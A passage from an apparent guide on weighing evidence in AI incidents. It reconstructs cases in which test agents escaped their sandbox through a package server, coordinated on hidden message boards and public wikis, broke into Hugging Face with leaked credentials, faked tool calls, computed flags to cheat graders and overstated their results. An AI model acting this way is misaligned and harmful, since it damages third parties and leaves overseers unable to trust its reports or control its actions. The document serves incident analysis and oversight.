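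The problem is harder with physical products, because a person has to make them. Suppose a volunteer with an AI adviser produces a harmless stand-in for a dangerous chemical. A laboratory can identify the substance and measure its purity, but it can't determine whether the volunteer followed the AI's advice, already knew the method or found it in a textbook. If six of ten volunteers succeed with the AI and five of ten succeed without it, the AI may have contributed very little. The product shows that the person and the AI together were able to make it, but the claim that the AI supplied the skill needs separate evidence.

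The target's server records are valuable because the agent and its operators usually don't write them. They can show that a request arrived at a certain time from a certain address and that a page or setting changed. The Hugging Face break-in first became public this way when the company disclosed it on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). Server records rarely show what the visitor was trying to do or whether it was a person or a program.

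The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, ran into these limits when it searched its own platforms for OpenAI's agents. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the foundation identified edits it believes the agents made, almost all in "sandbox" areas meant for practice. It also found millions of automated requests. A few edits changed the configuration of a citation tool, and Wikimedia called these "potentially malicious" because it thought the agents wanted to use the tool to fetch data from other sites. Wikimedia has a record of the edits, but it inferred their purpose from what the changes would have done.

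Causes are harder to establish than events. Wikimedia said the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its data services in May. Its records can show both the heavy traffic and the outage, but to show that the traffic caused the outage, Wikimedia would have to rule out anything else that was straining the service at the time. OpenAI has said it is working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, and Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* notes that OpenAI has not independently verified that its agents contributed to the outage.

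Wikimedia also said it found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Such a finding is reassuring only if the records are complete, and an attacker who has fully taken over a target may have been able to edit them.

Network records show which machines exchanged data, when and how much, though encryption often hides the content. In the invented case, they could help the team distinguish between explanations that the transcript can't separate. If the gateway recorded a connection from the test machine just before the file appeared and a login with the administrator's password, the leftover password becomes the best explanation. If the connection came from a colleague's laptop, the team should talk to the colleague. If the gateway recorded no login but data still went through, an unknown flaw becomes much more plausible, although the gateway may also have failed to record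 a login.

Billing records are less detailed. A cloud company's bill can show that somebody rented a machine for six hours, and a model provider's usage count can show that the system was still producing text during the missing forty minutes. If the count stopped before the file appeared, the system probably did not copy the file itself, unless it had left a program running. Billing records can't show what the text said or what anyone used the machine for. They are useful mainly because the companies keep them for their own reasons, and neither the agent nor the testing team is likely to have altered them.

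Pages on other people's websites can preserve an agent's own words, which makes them the closest thing to a transcript outside the log. Their content still needs the same caution as any other statement. A post claiming that a trick works shows only that somebody posted the claim. The exception is when the agent was not supposed to be able to post, because then the post itself is evidence of the capability.

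### Tracing the agents on a German wiki

That exception arose on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. On 4 September 2026, researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that AI agents had left there in May and June. The team, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, had none of the AI developer's logs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

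The posts came from agents working on timed research questions in several rounds. Agents that had already seen a question left answers and source links for others. DCNews' *Mai mulţi agenţi AI autonomi au folosit un site "wiki" public* reports that the researchers saw the first attempt to edit a public wiki on 11 May and the first successful post on DseWiki on 24 May, and that large-scale coordination began on 16 June. When a moderator started deleting pages, agents created backups with names beginning "ZZZ", apparently so that he would reach them last.

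In the original tests, a correct answer from one of these agents no longer showed that the agent had found it, since another agent might have found it in a different run and posted it on the wiki.

The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI using several clues of very unequal strength.

The most obvious traces were the names the agents used. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents posted under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", and that about half the accounts referred to OpenAI. But names on this wiki were not reliable proof of identity, because anyone can choose a name, and the agents themselves set up an account with a name almost identical to a site administrator's, according to wallstreet-online's *OpenAI-KI missbrauchte deutschsprachiges Wiki für Austausch*.

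About 98.5% of the edits came from network addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that rents out computers. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other organisations. The addresses fit the theory but do little to distinguish OpenAI from other Azure customers.

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* notes that the researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, a service OpenAI uses to fetch web pages. This traffic is harder to dismiss because it points to OpenAI's software, though an outside customer, rather than OpenAI's staff, might have been using that software.

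The timing was the best evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. On 21 June, addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco appeared in the wiki's records for the first time, browsing the way a person would. The editing stopped the next day. The researchers took this to mean that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. An outsider posing as OpenAI could have picked the names and rented the Azure machines, but would not have known to stop the day after OpenAI's staff visited the wiki.

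The timing has other possible explanations, since the moderator was deleting pages at the time and the agents may have moved elsewhere. A later count by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI includes sites that agents used as late as July. The timing is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI was connected with these agents than that it stopped all of them on 22 June.

Custody was fairly good, because the wiki's hosts kept the edit history, not OpenAI or its agents. The researchers published the rebuilt pages, so readers could check quotations. The agents had looked for weaknesses in the site and tried to change how it worked, which raises a small doubt about whether they could also have altered the history.

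The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably deployed the agents internally. Dima (2026), in *Agenți AI asociați cu OpenAI au găsit o cale de a comunica*, reports that they called the analysis preliminary. They could not see the agents' instructions or establish the agents' objectives or whether the tasks belonged to training or testing. The researchers said that the agents should have been able to read the web but not write to it, yet the wiki shows that they did write to it. Only OpenAI has the information needed to tell whether the agents got round a working restriction and how firm it was. An evaluator should therefore credit the coordination almost without reservation and be somewhat less sure that the agents defeated a control.

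*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper on how to investigate such events, identified this gap before the wiki case. It points out that public data usually leave out an agent's chain of thought and browser history, and working out why an incident happened may take activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. Outsiders reading a wiki have almost none of these.

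### What OpenAI has confirmed and denied

OpenAI first said that it had not had a chance to examine the report and that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. A day after publication, it posted a statement referring to "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the statement in full. This settled, at least in general terms, who had run the agents, because a company has little reason to falsely claim an embarrassing incident.

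In its statement, OpenAI confirmed much less than the researchers had alleged. It did not give the number of posts, describe the agents' instructions or say when it had found out. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not immediately reply when Reuters asked what it had known, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The company denied that its lawyers had pressured employees over the matter. It said it had regarded the episode as similar to misbehaviour already described in its research publications, and promised a framework for reporting such incidents.

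Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher affiliated with King's College London, described the agents' attempts to change how the site worked as attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed that description after reviewing the available material, though the two sides may agree about what the agents edited. "Hacking" can mean any attempt to make a site do something its owner did not intend, or only breaking into a protected system. An evaluator who credits a "hacking capability" based on the wiki should say which meaning they are using.

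### The other websites

The German wiki gave other people something to search for. A Reuters story of 9 September, published by CNA as *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reported that six sets of investigators said they had found OpenAI's agents on more than ten other sites. These included a wiki that a Massachusetts teacher made for a chemistry class, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto.

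Many of the investigators looked for strings of text that appeared on both the German wiki and another site around the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for work on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Some traced posts to Azure addresses.

A long identical string is better evidence than an Azure address, because two unrelated parties are unlikely to write the same one independently. Somebody could have copied it from the wiki, but hardly anyone outside the swarm had reason to read those pages in May or June. A match in a post made after 4 September, when the researchers published the pages, would be much weaker evidence. The date of a post therefore matters almost as much as its content, and a good investigator would check it against the site's own records.

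Yoon counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group 23, and the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff at least 10. Reuters could not verify each claim. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. It adds that nobody has independently confirmed much of this activity or tied most of the new sites to any company.

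The counts may be wrong in both directions. One volunteer, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the researchers' data to his own AI agent and told it to search for similar names and phrases. Such a search finds agents that behave like the ones on the German wiki, so it misses agents that used other names or wrote in code, and it may pick up unrelated agents with similar behavior. Von Arx said all the estimates were incomplete, and her colleague Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the original report.

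OpenAI has not said how many sites its agents used, even when asked about the additional ones. Its statement mentioned "several internet sites" without naming any, and Axios understood the company to have acknowledged only the German wiki. OpenAI told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that it was still reviewing agent activity, starting with the most serious effects on third parties, and had found nothing else of the severity or scale of the Hugging Face incident. The man who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. An updated version of that story, Satter and Seetharaman's *Selon des chercheurs, les agents rebelles d'OpenAI auraient utilisé au moins dix*, adds that OpenAI is contacting site owners.

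OpenAI's admission should only slightly raise confidence that the agents wrote to the further sites. It shows that the agents wrote to more than one site, and that the researchers' method attributed the German wiki correctly. But that attribution relied on thousands of posts and on visits from OpenAI's network. Many of the later finds are only a handful of posts with no such visits, so each needs its own evidence. An evaluator can reasonably accept that there were several other sites without accepting any particular list.

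### Two reports on AI-run attacks

In the German wiki case, outsiders had the traces while the developer had the logs. Outsiders have had less evidence in cases that the developer itself revealed.

In November 2025, Anthropic published an account of a spying campaign that it called GTG-1002. It said a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that the AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Because Anthropic operated the service, it could see the attackers' requests and Claude's responses.

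Readers could see very little of this. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are the network addresses, file fingerprints and similar details that let other organisations search their own records for the same intruder. A company that had suffered an unexplained break-in could have used them to check its server records for a match, which would have tested Anthropic's account independently. Without them, readers had to take Anthropic's word that the campaign existed, who the attackers were and how much of the work the AI did.

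Anthropic reported that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders may have been able to check parts of its account in private. Withholding such details can be justified, since they may identify victims or warn the attackers, but a good reason for withholding evidence doesn't give readers any more grounds for believing the claim.

The 80% to 90% figure is the hardest part to assess because it depends on what counts as a unit of work. A person who chooses the target and approves the break-in may type only a few lines. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that did not work. Claude's records therefore can't establish which intrusions succeeded without records from the targets.

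The cybersecurity company Gambit Security used recovered forensic material, including the attacker's conversations with Claude, in its 2026 report on breaches of nine Mexican government bodies. Such conversations help show whether the attacker or the AI supplied the skill, which a victim's server records usually don't reveal. The AI supplied much of it if the attacker asked for a result in general terms and the AI worked out the steps, but very little if the attacker dictated each step.

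Readers of Gambit's report can follow its reasoning from specific evidence and object to a step they find weak, which readers of Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 mostly could not do. Anthropic also told Bloomberg that it had investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, so an outside company and the developer agreed that someone had misused Claude.

Custody is the weaker part of Gambit's case. Readers have to trust the company about where the material came from and whether it is complete, and the company may benefit from an alarming story because it sells security services. An attacker might also have deleted or edited some of the material before anyone recovered it. When Claude says in a conversation that it has entered a government system, that is only Claude's own claim, like the logins it claimed in the GTG-1002 campaign. The entry should be checked on the government's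 own servers.

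## How was the Hugging Face break-in reconstructed from partial records?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. No single record covers the whole event. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers each reconstructed part of it from incomplete records, and the outside team also measured how much was missing from its records.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to take ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had impossible tasks because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in, and these agents began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another on Artifactory, the internal server that supplied their software packages,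 and reach the internet through it. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day, agents got Hugging Face's servers to run their commands, and they spread through the company's systems until it shut them out on 13 July.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test.

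### The records and who wrote them

The outside team consisted of two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between late July and mid-August. METR published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

| Record | Who wrote it | What it shows best |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts with raw chain of thought | OpenAI's test software | What each agent did, and its written reasoning |
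| A copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files | The agents | What the agents told one another |
| A reconstruction of about 17,600 actions | Hugging Face, from logs the agents left | The course of the intrusion |
| A technical report | OpenAI | Exact times, alerts and OpenAI's response |
| Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI staff, speaking to METR | How OpenAI had assembled the data |

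Most of this evidence came through OpenAI. METR could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself, and it relied on the two companies for the technical details of the break-in.

Hugging Face's reconstruction is the main exception. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying it recovered the actions from the agents' logs on a code sandbox they had used. The sandbox was apparently the rented cloud machine that METR describes as a staging ground for the attack. If so, OpenAI did not control those logs, but the agents may have been able to change them. The total number of actions also covers more than the attack on Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 3,779 of them to 9 July, the day before an agent found the credentials.

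OpenAI and Hugging Face did not know at first that they were investigating the same event. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an autonomous AI agent system without identifying whose it was. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

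Hugging Face found two credentials that matched OpenAI's records, the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, and an account on an outside storage service where OpenAI had found its agents' files. The credentials alone would only be suggestive, since unrelated intruders can obtain the same leaked credentials, but an unrelated intruder is very unlikely to have left all three kinds of evidence.

### What was missing or altered

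When an agent's container reset, the agent lost the latest part of its transcript and its memory returned to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending some messages it had written. METR estimates that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board.

Other transcripts stopped too soon. METR matched three messages to agents whose transcripts had ended 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours earlier. The third message came from a background program, so the agent may already have finished.

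The agents also communicated outside the board, leaving messages in other parts of Artifactory and passing files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copied board holds at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory. METR thought this estimate was consistent with what it had seen but did not check it carefully.

The board may also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran Artifactory. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages and never saw one succeed, but it had no transcripts of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It considers significant changes to the board unlikely but can't rule them out.

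METR's estimate that 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool calls is based on 96 clear cases. The true number is probably higher, because METR's AI-based search missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the board. METR found only crude fakes. A perfect fake would be undetectable, but METR argues that agents able to produce one would also have left some partly successful attempts, and it saw none. This is a good reason to doubt that large parts of the transcripts are faked, but a weaker reason to trust any single line.

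OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log, though METR guessed that a model grading the runs would have used the same kind of transcript METR received. METR's finding deserves more weight because METR describes a specific transcript in which the recorded result does not fit the recorded command.

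### How METR measured the gap

METR used the message board to check the transcripts. An agent had to take some action to post a message, so if the transcripts were complete, every message could be traced to an action in one of them. The share of messages that can't be traced is an estimate of how much of the transcripts is missing. This works because different software kept the two records, so a reset that wiped part of a transcript did not affect the board.

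In early August, METR first tried to estimate how much of the attack its roughly 285 transcripts covered. It drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%, which meant METR had spent two visits studying less than a third of the attack.

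OpenAI had picked those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. That is a sensible way to find attackers, but it can't show what share of the agents took part, because agents that stayed out of the attack were less likely to be picked. For METR's third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had.

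METR then drew a new sample of 100 messages, leaving out fragments of files. The results were:

- For 93 messages, it found the exact action that wrote them.
- For six more, it could identify the agent, or an agent whose script had posted the message, but not the action. The usual reason was a reset or a transcript that stopped early.
- For one message, it found no author.

METR's more detailed breakdown of these cases adds up to 101, so it seems to have counted one message twice, which makes little difference.

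METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that it had records of a bit over 90% of that activity. The difference is activity by known agents that their transcripts do not show. With a sample of 100, at the 95% confidence level, a result of 99 is compatible with a true share of about 95%, and a result of 93 with anything from about 86% to 97%.

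Both figures cover only activity on the board, because OpenAI selected transcripts that mentioned the board and METR drew its sample from it. Neither would include an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. AI agents did the tracing, and METR found them unreliable.

The missing part includes the ends of some runs, where agents submit their answers, so it isn't a random sample either. METR says these missing endings are one reason it saw few submissions. The team in the invented case has the same problem with its last forty minutes.

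### Putting times on the actions

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between, so METR could not tell which agent had discovered something and which had copied it.

Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they asked the computer for the date. METR used these moments as fixed points and spaced the actions between them evenly in time. If an agent saw 10:00 at one step and 10:10 twenty steps later, the step halfway between would get a time of 10:05.

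To test the method, METR hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so a hidden one usually has a close neighbour.

To check its timeline, METR asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. METR's times were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions that were fixed points, and to within a few minutes for the ten that lay between fixed points. Twenty actions are too few to reveal rare large errors, and METR accepts that some times near the beginning or end of a run may be off by hours.

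Timestamp errors hardly matter for the main events. METR puts the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server at around 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI's report gives 16:07. Smaller claims about which agent did something first are less certain. METR found three agents that seem to have faked tool calls before the agent whose announcement made the idea popular, but it says wrong timestamps could explain this.

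### Why a correct flag proved little

The test software calculated each flag from details of the task and a secret value that was still at its default setting, so the agents could work out flags without breaking in. Within an hour of the board's first message, an agent suggested that others could do the same calculation. Another agent later extracted the real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. After that, any agent that read the board could produce the right flag without touching its target, so a correct flag no longer showed that an agent had broken in.

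The paper that describes ExploitGym led the agents to believe that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have cheated successfully just by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search.

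Judging by OpenAI's figures, some flags from ExploitGym may have been unearned. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. If they are right, models have produced correct answers for at least 70 or so of those tasks by calculating the flag or by some other route. But the developers may have overestimated how many tasks are impossible.

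A missing flag also proved little. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the test probably shut them down before they could submit an answer. METR did not closely investigate what other agents submitted. An evaluator with only the scores from these runs would learn very little about the agents' hacking ability, but the break-in at Hugging Face is strong evidence of it.

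### What changed as the data grew

METR began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the board. During METR's first visit, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and then, late on the last day, a copy of the full board. METR wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions. After the second visit, it was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been.

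Some of METR's early readings were wrong. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the board, and METR took it for a stage in a joint project. With the larger collection, METR could match messages to the agents that wrote them, and it learned that PHASEONE was usually the name of one of the main organisers, an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

METR also did not find the faked tool calls until the third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and METR found them after it followed up the results and searched specifically for tampering. Until then, finding none had been weak evidence that the transcripts were sound.

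Hugging Face's account changed too. In its first notice, the company reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the reconstruction of 27 July added the detailed timeline and more about what the agents had reached. He also warns against reading too much into the reassuring parts, because some data may have left even if the logs a company reviewed show no bulk copying.

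### How far to trust each conclusion

The best-supported conclusion is that OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers and ran commands there. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, OpenAI admitted responsibility, and METR read transcripts of agents carrying out the intrusion. METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it wrote its own, yet the times the two reports give for the main steps agree to within minutes. But both reports relied on OpenAI's data, so Hugging Face's evidence is the more valuable confirmation.

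Some details are less settled. METR says the agent that found the exposed credentials had two that worked, while OpenAI says it had 14. The break-in can be credited without resolving this discrepancy.

There is also good evidence that hundreds of agents took part. METR put the number at about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and that count would have to be very wrong for the true number to be only a few dozen. But the count came from an AI classifier and included agents that had only done preparatory work, such as searching for exposed credentials. Some agents may have joined only briefly.

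The count also doesn't mean that each of the 700 agents could have broken into Hugging Face on its own, because once one agent had posted a working method, the others only had to copy it. For example, OpenAI reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran commands on a Hugging Face worker by reproducing a method that another agent had used. An evaluator should credit GPT-5.6 Sol with being able to use such a method, but this episode does not show that it could have discovered one.

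The agents' motives can only be estimated. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled the main motive as learning how the scorer worked for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and says that the two motives were often hard to separate. Hugging Face inferred the motive from the agents' actions, but an agent would search the same private datasets for either reason. An evaluator can still be confident that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, because both explanations amount to cheating.

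METR believes the group of agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It adds in a note that this is hard to know without further experiments, and that some of the cooperation may have distracted the agents more than it helped them.

The strongest evidence that the agents cooperated comes from cases where one had to give up its own run. Some agents set up programs that would report on the scorer after the agents had submitted their answers and shut down. An agent working alone would have gained nothing from this, because it would no longer have been running to receive the report.

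It is harder to tell whether the break-in itself required agents to cooperate. METR identifies one agent as the first to get files out of a Hugging Face server and another as the first to run commands there, about eleven hours later. OpenAI's report attributes the principal chain of the compromise to "an instance" of its research model, which suggests a single agent, but its detailed narrative also describes several. The second agent may have depended on the first one's discovery or got in without it. The difference matters for safety decisions because a developer can make cooperation harder by isolating its agents properly, but isolation would do little to stop a model that can carry out the whole attack alone.

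### Objections to the scope, time and access

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, supplied almost all the data and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The investigation could therefore have missed anything the company preferred to keep out of it.

The agreed scope was seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how far the security breach went and how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI said it chose the dates because agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those limits are reasonable for studying one attack, but they excluded earlier events an outsider would want to know about. OpenAI's researchers told METR that the models had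 been improvising message boards since at least May, and the agents' posts on the German wiki also predate the agreed period.

OpenAI's own report covers some of what METR left out, and parts of it are unflattering. It says that staff had already linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it, an admission the company had little reason to invent. The report also makes claims that favour OpenAI, for example that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR was not asked to check such claims, so they should carry less weight.

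METR had only six days to study over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It ran twelve AI searches over the full collection but lacked time to absorb much of the output from three of them. METR says it could not have done a comparable investigation in that time without AI help, and that it is less confident about this incident than it would be about a simpler one that people could study by hand.

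METR had also asked for broader data in early August. OpenAI said that assembling everything would take much longer, and METR agreed to go ahead as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI provided the larger collection after the tracing exercise had shown how much was missing. OpenAI deserves credit for repeating the unflattering measurement on a larger sample and then acting on the result. But if METR had not measured its coverage, it might have published a report based on less than a third of the attack. Even at the end, METR could not run the internal model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

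METR says OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected its judgement in drafting and editing the report, though it stands by the substance. Readers can reasonably trust what METR says it found and be more cautious about its tone and emphasis.

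Outsiders still depend most on OpenAI's word for the period before 7 July. METR saw a single transcript from that period, and OpenAI assured METR that no critical steps were missing between 26 June and 6 July. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the Artifactory server with a new one, which had none of the earlier messages. But OpenAI's report says the company preserved the old server's storage when it took the machine offline, so another investigator may still be able to check.

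## When do several sources add up to proof?

The agreement between METR's and OpenAI's timelines of the Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence because both relied on OpenAI's data. An evaluator combining several partial sources needs to account for where each one came from, and can do so with probability theory, using only multiplication.

### Multiplying the odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4. An evaluator's odds before considering a piece of evidence are the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are the posterior odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

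posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

With several pieces of evidence, the evaluator multiplies by each ratio in turn. But each ratio has to take account of the evidence already counted. If H is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence, the ratio for the second piece is

P(E₂ | E₁ and H) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁ and not H)

Given the first piece of evidence, the evaluator needs to estimate how much more probable the second is if the claim is true than if it is false. People often skip this step, which causes most of the mistakes described in this section.

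In the invented case, suppose the claim is that the AI system itself sent the file out of the closed network. All the figures that follow are illustrative. After finding the file but before checking anything else, the team puts the odds at 1 to 4, because a colleague's forgotten connection seems more likely. The team then obtains three pieces of evidence:

- The receiving server's record shows that the file came from the test machine ten minutes after the log stopped. The team thinks there was an 80% chance of such a record if the system sent the file and a 4% chance if it did not, which gives a ratio of 20.
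- The operator on shift wrote a note that the system had got out. The team puts the chance of such a note at 60% if the claim is true and 15% if it is false, for a ratio of 4.
- A copy of the system's closing summary, in which it claims to have got out, survived in the team's chat channel. Because the system often overstates what it has done, the team puts the chances at 90% and 60%, for a ratio of 1.5.

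Multiplying 1/4 by 20, 4 and 1.5 gives 30, so the posterior odds are 30 to 1, or about 97%.

That figure depends on the prior odds. A colleague who thought a break-out much less likely and started from 1 to 40 would finish at 3 to 1, or 75%, on the same evidence. Neither starting point is a measurement, but writing them down shows that the colleagues disagree about how likely break-outs are in general, not about what the server recorded.

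The 97% also applies only to the claim that the system sent the file. The server's record would look much the same whether the system exploited an unknown flaw or used a leftover password, so its likelihood ratio between the two is close to 1. If the team thinks a leftover password is three times as likely as an unknown flaw, and nothing else explains how the system got out, the probability that it exploited an unknown flaw is about 24% (a quarter of 97%).

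### When one source has read another

Now suppose the operator had read the system's summary in the chat channel before writing the note. The same note is then much weaker evidence, because someone who had just read that the system got out would probably repeat the claim even if it were false. The team puts the chance of seeing this note at 90% if the claim is true and 75% if it is false, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.2 and the posterior odds fall to 9 to 1.

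| | Operator had not read the summary | Operator had read the summary |
|---|---|---|
| With the server's record | 97% | 90% |
| Without the server's record | 60% | 31% |

If the team has the server's record, learning what the operator had read lowers the probability that the claim is true by seven percentage points. Without that record, the same discovery takes the claim from probably true to probably false. Agreement between sources counts only to the extent that they could have erred separately. The server's record could also be wrong, but whatever made it wrong would probably not have made the operator wrong too.

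The team may not know whether the operator had read the summary. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* (2014) handles such cases, where the probabilities behind a ratio are uncertain, by calculating upper and lower limits. In one example, a robot's sensors may have come from either of two factories. The factory determines both how often a sensor detects something real and how often it gives a false alarm, so the unknown probabilities come in pairs.

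The same reasoning applies to the operator's note. Its ratio is 4 (60% over 15%) if the operator had not read the summary, and 1.2 (90% over 75%) if they had. Taking the most extreme figures from each pair would give a range of 0.8 to 6, but both endpoints are impossible because they mix figures from the two cases. If the team thinks the cases equally likely, the average chances are 75% and 45%, which gives a ratio of about 1.7, much closer to 1.2 than to 4. Even a suspicion that one source copied another should therefore remove most of the copying source's weight. It would be better still to ask the operator whether they had read the summary.

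### How sources come to agree falsely

Sources can share an error without anyone lying. Four causes are likely to come up often in AI testing:

- A shared log. Two analysts who read the same transcript inherit the same gaps and the same false entries.
- A shared briefing. If a manager opens the investigation by telling everyone that the agent escaped overnight, later interviews may bring back the manager's version three or four times.
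- Copied summaries. An agent's summary can pass into an incident ticket, then into a slide and a press statement. A reader who finds all four documents has one source.
- The same AI model as judge. Asking one model to grade a transcript five times produces five verdicts with the same blind spots. If the judge is also the model that acted in the test, it may find the agent's mistakes convincing for the same reasons that the agent made them.

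Some experimental evidence supports the concern about AI judges. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopted an outside source's error more often when it matched an answer they already found plausible than when an equally common error did not. Experimenters who test a model with arbitrary wrong values can therefore miss the most dangerous case, an error the model already finds plausible. Models also gave a message more or less weight depending on its claimed source, even when nothing in the transcript authenticated the claim. The experiments concern how models use outside information, so applying them to judges of dangerous-capability tests is an inference, but a natural one, since a judge reading a transcript also decides how far to believe someone else's text.

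There is a formula for how much repeated evidence is worth when the errors are related. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), on how generative AI produces false positives in science, considers *n* results that each measure the same thing, where every pair has the same correlation ρ. Zero means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The results carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

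*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

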